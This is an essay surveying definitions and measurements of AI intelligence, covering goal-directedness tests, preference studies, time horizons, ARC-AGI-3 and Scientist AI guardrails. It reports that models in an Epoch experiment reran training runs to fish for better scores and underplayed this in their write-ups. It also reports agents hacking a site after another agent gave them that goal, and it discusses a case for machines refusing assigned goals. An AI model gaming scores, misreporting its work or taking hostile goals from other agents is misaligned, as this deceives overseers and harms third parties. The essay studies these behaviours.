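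The theorem is simple, but it is hard to show that both numbers are small for a real system. Bengio and colleagues argue that R should be tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated errors, such as repeatedly underestimating the danger of different steps in the same plan, and few Predictors would make just those errors by chance. They argue that C should be modest because the training never rewards Predictors for causing harm. Both arguments are plausible, but harmful errors could still happen to correlate with something the training does reward. They suggest looking for such correlations by testing whether signals available during training can identify Predictors with dangerous patterns of error.

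So far this progress is mostly theoretical. The 2026 paper sets out what converting texts into records must achieve but doesn't provide a finished method. Its safety result doesn't cover misuse of an honest Predictor, harm from ordinary mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, or agents that developers build around the Predictor. The paper also doesn't fully solve the problem of extracting information that a system has but can't express in words.

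Scientist AI is meant to be useful even if others keep building agents. It could serve as a guardrail that estimates the harm an agent's proposed action might do and blocks the action if the risk is too high. In an example from *AI Safety* (2026), an agent proposes to install a software update, and the Predictor forecasts the likely consequences. The paper recommends combining such forecasts with independent checks and controls, so that safety doesn't depend entirely on the Predictor being right.

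One objection is that a system that can't experiment, search for information or use software will lose out to agents that can. Bengio and colleagues answer that people or separate code can do these things for the Predictor, as long as they use tools only to make the current answer more accurate. This would give an oracle many of the abilities of an agent. But if developers trained the Predictor on the results of its interactions with the world, they would bring back the incentive to influence events, which the design was meant to remove.

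## Language models and the agents built from them

A single language model can resemble a forecaster when it continues a half-finished story, an oracle when it answers a question about tax law, and a driver when it spends hours repairing software. The network is the same each time, so a goal-based definition seems to give it several amounts of intelligence.

A language model and an agent built from it differ in the program that runs the network. Given a text, the network produces a probability for each word or piece of a word that could come next. The program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Repeating these steps is enough to produce a story or an answer. To build an agent, developers also add to the text a description of tools such as a web browser or a way to run code. When the network writes a request for a tool in the agreed format, the program runs the tool,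 adds the result to the text and runs the network again. This loop continues until the network writes that the task is finished or the agent reaches a limit on time or money. The agent's memory may be just a file of notes that it can reread later.

An agent that has to find out why a website crashed might read the error log, change a line of code, run the tests, see them fail and try something else. It can therefore pass James's test of blocking the usual path to a result. A network that answers once and stops has no opportunity to pass this test.

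Companies disagree about which of these systems to call agents. OpenAI defines agents by their results, as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf" (quoted in Lassiter and Bent, *Defining AI Agents*, 2026). Anthropic defines them by control, requiring the language model to direct its own process and use of tools. In Legg and Hutter's sense, even the bare network is an agent, because it receives and produces text. Their term doesn't distinguish it from a system that can correct its actions after seeing their effects.

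### What has the capacity

A network with no program around it produces only a list of probabilities, so it is hard to credit the capacity to the network alone. But when two networks run in the same program with the same tools and one finishes far more tasks, the network explains the difference.

Most tests of agents measure the whole system, including the loop and the tools. The system's capacity can grow without further training, as when someone adds a tool for running code to a model that could previously only predict what the code would do. But an agent can have a tool and use it badly. Lassiter and Bent describe a Tool Dexterity Index, which gives an agent 1 point for the best use of a tool and subtracts 1 for misuse and 0.5 for ignoring a better tool. An agent that uses tools well six times, misuses them twice and ignores a better one twice scores (6 − 2 − 1)/10, or 0.3.

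A character that a language model produces can be much less able than the model itself. If a user asks for a chess game played by a nervous beginner, the beginner's blunders don't show how well the model could play. People may still credit the character with the intelligence, because a chatbot's answers usually read as if they came from one helpful, well-informed person, who seems to be the one with aims.

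The whole system is the right thing to measure when judging what an AI system can achieve, as long as the evaluator specifies which tools it had. The character the network plays matters more for how the system uses its abilities, because it affects which of the network's abilities appear and what purposes they serve.

### Simulators and role-play

The idea that the character and the network are separate comes from an earlier generation of models, trained mostly to predict text. In *Simulators* (2022), the pseudonymous writer janus argued that such a model is a simulator rather than an agent or an oracle. The laws of physics have no goals, although they govern people who do. Similarly, janus suggested, a model can continue a text by an honest scientist or by a swindler, and the goals belong to that character.

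Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role Play with Large Language Models*, illustrated a similar view with the game of twenty questions. A person who says "I've thought of something" has picked an object and has to stick to it, but a model that writes the same words may not have picked anything. After several answers, many objects still fit, and the model names one only when the player gives up. If the player regenerates that reply, the model may name a different object that fits the earlier answers just as well. Shanahan and colleagues therefore warned against assuming that a single, settled character lies behind the conversation. They also pointed out that the character can still do harm if it can act. A model with email access that plays a swindler can take real money, and on a goal-based definition that result counts however we describe what produced it.

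Developers have since added extensive training on tasks. In reinforcement learning, a model might try to fix a program many times, earning a reward whenever the program passes its tests. Training then makes the steps in successful attempts more likely. This selects for text that gets results, whether or not a human would have written it. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, credits this method with the gains in coding and mathematics. The method is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction.

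The older account still helps explain why one sentence of instructions can change how a model behaves. But it no longer supports the conclusion that a language model has no goals because it only predicts text.

### Having an ability and using it

On an ordinary test, a model that can't do something gets the same score as one that could but doesn't. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) tried to distinguish the two cases in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*. They defined goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use its resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, so it measures how fully a model uses the capabilities it has.

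The tasks involved toy blocks between 5 and 10 cm high. In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure a block as often as it liked, but each measurement had a random error of about 10 per cent. Averaging 25 measurements of a 10 cm block reduces the typical error from about 1 cm to about 0.2 cm.

To find out what a model could do, Everitt and colleagues gave it the single job of estimating a block's height and recorded its errors. They then simulated 10,000 times which tower it would have built if it had estimated that well in the full task. The score is

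GD = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of ability − random result)

Two blocks picked at random make a tower of 15 cm on average. If a model measures well enough to build a 17 cm tower but builds one of 16.5 cm, it scores (16.5 − 15)/(17 − 15), or 0.75. A model that measures less well and can reach only 16 cm scores 1 if it does so, even though its tower is shorter.

In other tasks, the model had to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. Sometimes it also had to build the towers while one action in five went wrong at random and passages from Wikipedia interrupted it. Everitt and colleagues tested eight models in March and April 2025, running each task 30 times with three, four and five blocks.

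Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once and wrote that it should probably measure again, but did not. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their full ability. GPT-4o was nearly perfect at building towers specified by someone else, but did no better than other models when it also had to plan them. The models' ranking stayed roughly the same from task to task. When Everitt and colleagues told Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it", its towers improved but were still well short of what its measuring skill allowed.

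A model can have goals and still score low. Everitt and colleagues note that developers may also have trained models to be brief and to finish promptly, which conflicts with taking a tenth measurement. People also cut a task short because of other goals. The scores are less useful today than the method, because the eight models are old by now and the experiment left out "thinking" models, which reason at length before acting, because they kept inventing the environment's replies.

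*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* tested GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small open model from OpenAI, on grids where it had to walk to a goal square. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When the researchers removed the door, the key became useless, but the model still picked it up in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its wrong moves were towards the key. Where two equally short paths led to the goal and one had a key on it, the model took the key 67 per cent of the time. It reached the goal in 71 per cent of those runs, compared with 76 per cent on the same grids without a key.

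Keys usually matter in the games and stories the model learned from. This is a simpler explanation of the last two experiments than a goal of collecting keys, which someone who saw only those experiments might infer. The researchers also recovered a rough map of the grid from the model's internal state, and the model's moves broadly agreed with this map. Some of its mistakes may therefore be like those of Levine's delivery drone, which headed for the right goal using a wrong map.

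### Consistent preferences

A model might also have goals that nobody gave it. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) looked for such goals by asking 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer. It used 500 outcomes, ranging from receiving a pet parrot to AIs gaining the legal right to own property, and asked each question several times with the options in both orders.

They then fitted a utility function to the answers. Each outcome x gets an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), which allows for answers that change from one occasion to the next. The probability of choosing x over y is

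P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

where Φ converts a number of standard deviations into a probability. If two outcomes have average utilities of 2 and 1 and variances of 0.5 each, the model should choose the better one about 84 per cent of the time.

The preferences of larger models fitted a utility function better. A model that chose at random between each pair of three outcomes would have circular preferences, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, a quarter of the time, because two of the eight possible patterns are circular. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent were. Their preferences between gambles also came closer to expected utility. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time. Some of the preferences were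 disturbing. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

These results go further than the theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern, whose conditions any behaviour can satisfy under some description. The researchers fixed the list of outcomes in advance, so the models could have failed to rank them consistently. But a consistent ranking is evidence of a goal only if it affects what the system does. A film critic can rank 500 films consistently without doing anything to get such films made.

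A model's choices may also reflect more than one ranking. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tests the assumption that a model has one ranking plus random noise. If so, a model that chose A over B 70 per cent of the time and B over C 80 per cent of the time would have to choose A over C at least 80 per cent of the time. The study finds systematic violations of this rule, even with the wording and order of the options held fixed, and concludes that several rankings explain the choices better than one does. Both findings can be right, because a model that chose A over C only 60 per cent of the time would break the rule without its majority choices forming a cycle.

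How researchers measure a model's preferences also matters. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) had models choose between actions with uncertain results, where they had to weigh, for example, the harm of a false alarm against that of a missed case. Preferences inferred from these choices described the models' later actions substantially better than the preferences the models stated.

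Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether the rankings motivate behaviour. They first repeated the preference experiment with seven models, and the fitted utilities correctly predicted 94 per cent of the choices held back from the fitting. They then asked the models to produce competition entries, which included essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations from Chinese. If an entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low. Three other models judged the entries in pairs without knowing what was at stake.

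| Comparison | How often the first version won |
|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome at stake or low-ranked one | 51.2% |
| Told to make a strong effort or not | 76.8% |
| Told it was "world-class" or "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome at stake or none | 40.5% |

The first result is indistinguishable from chance, and the second shows that the models could have written better. If they had treated the sponsor as a fiction, the harmful outcomes should have made no difference either. Zhou and Ackerman had chosen harmful causes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid. So an aversion from training affected the work, while the models' own rankings of lives and policies did not. The experiment covers only writing, mostly by models that were not the top ones at the time, so it can't rule out a preference that affects a long task with real consequences. But it does show that we can't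 infer such a preference from a consistent set of answers.

### How long a task an agent can finish

There is much more evidence about goals that people assign. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures the time horizon of AI agents. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and has the agents attempt the same tasks. An agent usually succeeds less often on tasks that take people longer, and its time horizon is the human completion time at which a fitted curve falls to 50 per cent success. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the best public models at up to 27 hours in November 2026, on new and harder tasks with checkable answers. The figure was about an hour in March 2025, and it now doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

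The 27 hours are how long a person would need, not how long the agent works. The agent fails half the time on tasks of this length. If a job consisted of three such tasks and failing any of them ruined it, the agent would complete about one job in eight.

Under the definition, a time horizon measures how demanding a goal a system can reach when a tester supplies the goal, within a fairly narrow range of environments. Measuring difficulty in human time avoids Toby Ord's objection to counting bits. A person can write the program for ten million alternating digits in a minute but needs much longer for the song, so the song correctly counts as harder. But the measure then depends on people, and an hour of human work isn't a constant unit of difficulty for an AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks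 of 2 minutes and of 30 minutes were almost equally hard for them. Extending a time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

The human times are uncertain too, since METR averaged only the successful attempts. The pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculated that a systematic error as large as the differences between people would multiply or divide the horizons by 2.3, turning 27 hours into 62 or 12. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis, so the trend is better established than any single horizon.

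Performance falls when success is harder to check. METR also asked models to design new evaluations for its researchers. According to Newsroom America, the staff found none of the evaluations useful, although they rated the newest models "borderline above the bar" and those of a year earlier clearly below it. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the horizons that OpenAI and Google measure in their own work with estimates extrapolated from METR's chart. At 80 per cent success, the estimates are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. The companies measured whatever tasks their employees gave the models, so the figures are not directly comparable, but a gap that large is hard to explain by the choice of tasks alone.

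*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., October 2025) covers a wider range of goals. Agents attempted real freelance projects that clients had paid for, in fields such as architecture, video animation and game development. People then judged whether a client would accept each result as at least as good as the professional's. The best agent met this standard in 2.5 per cent of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for its model Claude Fable 5.2.

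This is close to the ordinary idea of achieving goals in many situations. The client sets the goal, the agent has to work out what it requires, and an almost finished project counts as a failure. But the test only covers work that someone can deliver as a file, and the agent doesn't have to find the client or decide which projects are worth doing. The research group Epoch AI gives partial credit in a similar test of its own staff's work, which includes graphic design and planning research. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports an average of 65 per cent for the best models on that test.

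### Inventing a method

Epoch AI also tested whether agents could invent something. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked two models to develop a new technique for the later stages of training a language model. They compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent human invention in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper that introduced it. Each had 3,000 hours of graphics-processor time and no internet access.

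OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35 per cent of the human method's gain on a generous assessment, but its technique slowed training down. Owen and Bye put the figure at 15 per cent after adjusting for the slowdown and counting only the legitimate part of the result. Even this smaller gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 made no real improvement.

Both models reported more than they had achieved. They repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the best scores, which makes a useless method look good. If scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will beat the average by about 1.5 points. Claude Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. Owen and Bye leave open whether this was deliberate cheating, confusion or incoherent behaviour.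 In any case, the models pursued a higher score when the researchers wanted a better method, so a test based only on the score would have overstated the models' ability to reach the intended goal.

Newer models that had probably learned about the human method in training did better but still didn't match it, so having the idea was not the only obstacle. This result comes from one task, and Owen and Bye say that recent models score far better than those of a year ago would have. The result also contrasts with mathematics, where AI systems have solved famous open problems this year. A proof is either valid or not, but finding out whether a training method works takes long, noisy experiments.

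In all these tests, the system is given a goal, so the results are strong evidence that it can reach assigned goals but little evidence of what it would pursue if it weren't given one. If a network has a lasting goal, it should work towards that goal across many tasks that don't mention it. So far, the preference experiments have found consistent rankings but only weak signs of such effort. An agent can still pursue a goal that no person chose. Levine describes an incident in July 2026 in which hundreds of AI agents set about hacking Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, after another AI agent gave them that goal.

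## What other definitions count: learning, understanding and the choice of goals

A test that counts only the goals a system reaches doesn't show how quickly the system learned to reach them, whether it understood what it was doing or whether the goals were worth reaching. Goal-based definitions deliberately leave these out or treat them as means to success. Other definitions make one of them central, as some writers do with prediction.

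### Learning speed

Suppose a chess master and a ten-year-old who has hardly played any games both take up a new board game, and after ten rounds they play it equally well. The master can still achieve more at chess and in most of life. But many people would call the child brighter, because the child had less experience to draw on.

François Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, bases a definition on this kind of judgement. He argues that a machine's skill at a known task is poor evidence of intelligence, because its developers can produce that skill with built-in knowledge or training data. For example, a program could store a huge number of situations from a video game, each with a good move, and always use the move from the most similar one. With enough stored situations it would play superbly, but it would fail in any situation unlike them. OpenAI's program Five trained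 on 45,000 years of play in the video game Dota 2 and beat top human players. Within days of its public release, players who weren't champions found strategies that reliably beat it.

Skill at chess is better evidence of intelligence in a person than in a program, because a person has to learn the game. Chollet thinks people confuse a process with its product when they complain, as they sometimes do, that critics change the standard for intelligence whenever a machine masters something new. The researchers who wrote the first strong chess programs showed intelligence in doing so, but the programs didn't need intelligence to play.

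He therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill over a range of tasks. Leaving out some details, each task contributes

value × skill × generalization difficulty / (priors + experience)

and the system's intelligence is the average over all the tasks. Priors are the share of the solution that the system already has when it starts. Experience is the share that reaches it during training as relevant information it didn't have before. Generalization difficulty is the share that the system still has to supply, given what it started with and the shortest program that handles the training examples perfectly. Chollet measures all three by Kolmogorov complexity, so nobody can calculate them exactly.

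Suppose the shortest good strategy for the new board game takes 1,000 bits to describe. The master already knows 600 of them from other games, and the child knows 200. Ten rounds of play give each of them another 300, which leaves 100 bits for the master to work out and 500 for the child. If we set value and skill both at 1, the master scores 0.1/(0.6 + 0.3), or 0.11, and the child scores 0.5/(0.2 + 0.3), or 1.

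The master's knowledge of opera would hardly lower the score under this formula, because it has no bearing on the game. But useful knowledge does lower the score, which would seem perverse to anyone choosing a surgeon. In *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's definition, one speaker doubts that the "sprawling intuitive notion" of intelligence reduces to efficient learning, but accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence.

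Knowledge and fast learning both raise a system's score on Legg and Hutter's measure. How a system acquired its skill matters a great deal for predicting how it will cope with something new, though not for judging what it can do in familiar conditions. OpenAI Five, for example, looked as capable as the champions it beat until its opponents changed their play.

Chollet also rejects one scale for all possible minds. People are very good at finding the shortest route through a small number of points, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than a simple rule of always going to the farthest remaining point. He concludes that human intelligence is specialised and that any measure has to name the tasks it covers. For now, he would use tasks that matter to people.

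### A test with no instructions

Chollet later co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a series of tests based on his definition. In the first two, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids and has to infer the rule that turns one grid into the other. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes a third test, made up of small games. On each turn the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells, then presses one of a few keyboard keys or clicks on a cell. Nobody explains the controls, the rules or how to win. The designers avoid words, numbers and familiar symbols, such as pictures of keys, so habits like GPT-OSS-20B's picking up of keys don't help.

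The prompt for AI models says that they are playing a game and that their goal is to win, but they have to find out what winning consists of. The foundation calls this "goal-setting", although the designer of each game has already set the goal.

To score a level, the foundation divides a human baseline by the number of actions the player takes and squares the result. If people need 10 actions, a model that takes 20 scores 25 per cent and one that takes 100 scores 1 per cent. Later levels carry more weight. Only moves in the game count as actions, so thinking does not lower the score.

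The foundation also reports that humans can solve every game. Ten people tried each game, and it became eligible for the test if at least two of them finished all its levels. Some untrained people can therefore finish each game, but a typical person may not be able to finish them all.

The test has two main setups. In the standard setup, a model keeps only the notes it selects to carry forward. In the adapted setup, it also keeps its hidden reasoning between turns, and software compresses long conversations to fit in its memory.

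| Model | Date | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | 0.50% | No score |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 79% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |

Claude Opus 4.6 had the best of the four scores at release. The next models, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, did no better, scoring 0.43 and 0.18 per cent in ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. The September scores come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize's *Results* lists the higher November scores without labelling the setup. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) gives the standard November scores in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* and *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

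The gap between the setups comes mostly from memory. With the same reasoning effort, GPT-6 Astra went from 62.7 to 98.6 per cent when it could keep its earlier reasoning. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* describes a similar gain for an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither change gave the model any information about the games. By contrast, a program built at Duke University by researchers who had studied some of the games raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0 to 97.1 per cent on one game but left it at 0 on another. Much of the intelligence behind the higher score therefore came from the researchers.

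In the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median successful human on 96 per cent of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to keep their lead on this measure. The best run cost about $340 a game, while the human testers received about $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses. A definition of intelligence that counted the cost of computing would still favour people.

These results show that the best models now learn unfamiliar games quickly. They don't give a value for Chollet's formula, because the number of actions measures only experience within the game. The formula also counts what the system knew beforehand, and nobody has measured how much of that knowledge helps. The foundation suspects that developers' training data already contained many examples like those in the two earlier tests. When the foundation tested Gemini 3 on ARC-AGI-2, the model used the test's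 own number code for colours, although the prompt never mentioned it. For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation keeps most games secret and makes them unlike the published ones, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

The test has also separated systems that once looked similar. According to ARC Prize, an October version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scores 94.5 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 and 5.81 per cent on ARC-AGI-3. Inferring a rule from given examples is evidently much easier than deciding what to try to find it.

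### Understanding

A system can give the right answer to a puzzle without being able to use the same idea elsewhere. *PotARCin* (2026) tests whether a model that has solved an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle has learned the rule well enough to reuse it in closely related tasks. Many people would call this a test of understanding. Some philosophers think no such test is enough, because whether a machine is intelligent depends on how it produces its answers.

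The standard case is Ned Block's lookup-table machine, which stores every sensible conversation of a certain length. The machine finds a stored conversation that begins with everything typed so far and prints the next line. If the person could say any of 1,000 things at each of 20 turns, the table would need 10⁶⁰ branches, billions of times the number of atoms in the Earth. Block's argument only requires the machine to be possible in principle. It would talk as well as a person, but Block thought it had the intelligence of a toaster, and he concluded that intelligent behaviour has to come from the right kind of information processing.

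In John Searle's Chinese room thought experiment, published in 1980, a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rule book in English. People pass him questions in Chinese, and he uses the rules to manipulate the symbols and passes back answers that a native speaker would accept. Searle argued that since the man doesn't understand Chinese, a computer doesn't understand a language just by running a program. Critics replied that the man is only one part of a system and that the whole system might understand. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rule book and do all the work in his head, and still not know what any of the symbols meant.

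Someone can agree with Block and still call Searle's room intelligent, because Block's machine does no reasoning during the conversation, while Searle's rule book might direct a great deal of it.

Legg and Hutter answer both by saying that only performance matters, so understanding counts only as far as it helps a system succeed. This answers Searle well if we want to know what a system can do. A drug designed by the room would work just as well even if nothing in the room understood the word for "drug". Leaving out understanding would matter if we were asking whether the system has experiences or deserves moral consideration, which the definition was never meant to decide.

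Block's machine is a bigger problem in practice, because every real test is finite. Chollet's program with its store of game situations is a small lookup table, and on those situations it does as well as a program that has inferred the rules. To tell the two programs apart, a tester has to use situations that nobody could have stored.

GPT-6 Astra passes this kind of test. In an experiment that allowed it to write code, it faced a maze with guards and moving patrols. It wrote programs for navigation, combat and the patrols' movements, and another to check its predictions against what happened. A system that does this has a working model of the game, which is the part of understanding that affects results. Searle would say that it still doesn't understand anything, which no test score could disprove.

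### A profile of abilities

A single score on a broad test of intelligence can hide a lack of lasting memory. An assistant who does excellent work but wakes each morning with no memory of the day before might do very well on the test, yet they couldn't do a job that depends on getting to know a client over several months.

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) try to avoid this by scoring abilities separately. They define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Their list of abilities comes from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from correlations between people's scores on different mental tests. The ten abilities, each worth 10 per cent of the total score, are general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, storing long-term memories,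 retrieving them, vision, hearing and speed.

GPT-4 (2023) scored 27 per cent in total, and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57 per cent. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, 7 out of 10 for reasoning, 4 for vision and 0 for storing long-term memories. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that a system could reach 90 per cent and still have a form of amnesia.

These totals are out of date, most obviously for reasoning. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning score in the annual ARC-AGI-2 competition rose from 24.03 to 91.25 per cent in a year.

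Changes in memory are harder to judge. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent that saves confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable programs in files, which it can reread once the earlier text has dropped out of its memory. It scored 75.56 on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-3, though nothing it learned during the games changed its network. Hendrycks and colleagues regard very long text windows as a workaround for missing memory, and would presumably say the same of these files. Under a goal-based definition, the agent gets full credit for whatever the files allow it to do. The files may work very well for a game that lasts an hour, but we should expect them to work less well for skills that people improve through months of practice and couldn't put into writing.

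The two approaches differ most in how they rate AlphaFold. It predicts protein structures far better than any person, but it would score almost nothing on the profile because that task isn't among the ten abilities. A profile of human abilities helps identify what an AI system lacks compared with a person. It provides little information about abilities that people don't have, which could affect the world just as much.

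Someone also has to choose which abilities to list and how to weight them. In *Unsocial Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) argue that such choices always express a view about which abilities are valuable. One of their examples is a 2023 essay by Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, who wrote that language models had already achieved the most important parts of AGI, while accepting that the models were unreliable at arithmetic and facts. Their claim rests on a judgement about which abilities matter most, as well as about what the models can do. Giving every ability 10 per cent is also a judgement, because it values speed exactly as much as reasoning, which few employers would do.

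### Choosing goals well

The philosopher Nick Bostrom described a machine whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. On a goal-based definition, this machine could be more intelligent than any person. Some people find that absurd because they think a truly intelligent being would realise that a world full of paperclips is worthless.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues use the term "instrumentality thesis" for the view that intelligence is only a means to whatever ends an agent has. They suggest an alternative view, that the ability to work out which goals are worth pursuing is itself a form of intelligence. A machine with this ability could question the goals people gave it and refuse some of them. They think calling something "intelligent" both describes and praises it, as calling it "healthy" does, so choosing a definition partly means deciding which machines are worth building.

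Aristotle distinguished skill from good aims in the *Nicomachean Ethics*. He described cleverness as the ability to hit whatever target one has set, which deserves praise if the target is noble and is villainy if the target is bad. Practical wisdom requires both cleverness and good ends. Goal-based definitions of intelligence describe something close to cleverness. This fits everyday speech, in which we can call a fraudster highly intelligent without approving of fraud.

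They leave out only the choice of final goals, so they cover more of what people mean by choosing goals than the paperclip example suggests. A student who wants to be useful and compares medicine with engineering is choosing a means, even though the choice produces a goal that may last for decades. An agent that works out what a client needs from a vague brief is also choosing a means.

Including the choice of goals would make the score depend on the values of whoever assigns it. Each side in a war would rate its own general as more intelligent, and the ratings would be little use for predicting who would win. Leaving final goals out is better for forecasting what a system can do. It does harm when someone treats a high score as a reason to let the system decide what people should aim for, because the score doesn't measure how well the system would decide that. Part of the argument about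 danger depends on a separate question, which is whether very capable systems would come to choose good goals by themselves.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want machines that can dissent, but such machines could refuse good orders as well as bad ones. Calling the ability to judge goals "intelligence" doesn't help determine whether a particular machine judges them well.

### Goals that nobody has settled yet

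Most tests of intelligence examine one person or system working alone. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues contrast this with a tradition, associated with the philosopher John Dewey, that regards democracy as a social form of intelligence. One of their examples is groups that managed community forests in India and Nepal. Women were the main users of the forests, but the groups' rules often allowed only one member per household, usually a man, and meetings took place when women were busy at home. Excluding women made the groups less fair and less efficient.

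A goal-based definition can explain the loss of efficiency, since the groups shut out the people who used the forests most. It can also treat a whole group as one agent, as it can a collection of AI services. Choosing the goal is harder, because people who use a forest in different ways may want different things from it, and the members first have to agree on what a good result would be. A measure that begins with a fixed reward leaves out how they reach that agreement, however well it scores what they do afterwards.

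Weinbaum and Veitas make a related objection to the assumption that an agent starts with its abilities and goal already in place. In Legg and Hutter's theory, the agent learns about an environment whose possible behaviour is fixed from the start. But when two people meet without knowing what the other wants, each is part of the other's environment, and both may form new aims as they talk. Weinbaum and Veitas propose to study "open-ended intelligence", the process through which a system comes to distinguish itself from its surroundings, makes sense of them and acquires goals. They compare this process to the way babies learn to talk, when nothing they say is clear at first.

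They admit that nobody can ever speak clearly about this concept, and it offers no way to rank two systems, so it can't replace a goal-based measure. Their objection still matters for AI, because a language model acquires any goals it has during training, and tests that supply a goal don't examine that process. ARC-AGI-3 doesn't examine it either, because somebody decided in advance what counts as winning each game. ARC Prize gives these fixed, closed-ended goals as one reason for not calling GPT-6 Astra AGI. It is now looking for ways to test open-ended innovation, which would presumably require a system to find a problem worth solving before solving it.

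## The argument from intelligence to benefits

Hopes for advanced AI usually rest on what intelligence has already done for people. The argument has four premises:

- People owe their achievements to their ability to reach goals.
- Machines can have more of this ability than people have.
- Having more of it makes it possible to reach more goals.
- The goals that machines reach will be ones that people share.

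Russell, who is better known for his warnings about AI, gives a version of this argument in *Human Compatible*. He writes that our civilisation is the product of our intelligence, so access to much greater intelligence could be enormously valuable. General-purpose AI could give everyone on Earth a respectable standard of living just by doing more cheaply what people already know how to do. He estimates that this would raise world output about tenfold, from $76 trillion to $750 trillion a year. If the gain is permanent, its present value at a 5% discount rate is about $13,500 trillion ($674 trillion divided by 0.05).

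*Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) presents a biological version of the argument before challenging it. Migratory birds' navigation and bats' echolocation each suit a particular way of life, whereas people can adapt almost any surroundings to themselves. On this view, building AGI continues what our ancestors began with the first stone tools.

The most detailed forecast is *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. He asks what could happen in the five to ten years after the arrival of "powerful AI", a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. The system could also use a computer as a remote worker does, direct laboratory equipment, work alone for weeks, and run as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. Amodei uses "intelligence" to mean a general capability for solving problems, which covers only the first of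 these properties. The others are means of acting, speed and numbers, so his forecast doesn't rest on intelligence alone.

The number of AI systems could matter even if they became no more capable. Genewein and colleagues conservatively estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI task falls by three quarters each year. At that rate, a task that costs $1 billion today would cost about $244,000 in six years and less than $1,000 in ten.

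### Marginal returns to intelligence

An air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring more pilots. Economists would say that the marginal return to pilots, meaning the gain from adding one more, is low. Amodei suggests thinking about intelligence in the same way, by asking how much being smarter would help with a given task, and how soon. He lists five things that can limit the answer:

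- The outside world has its own speed. Cells take time to grow, and many experiments can't begin until earlier ones have finished.
- Data may be missing. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
- Some systems are too complex or chaotic for anyone to predict far ahead.
- People impose constraints, through laws, habits and the behaviour of governments.
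- Physical laws set absolute limits, such as the speed of light.

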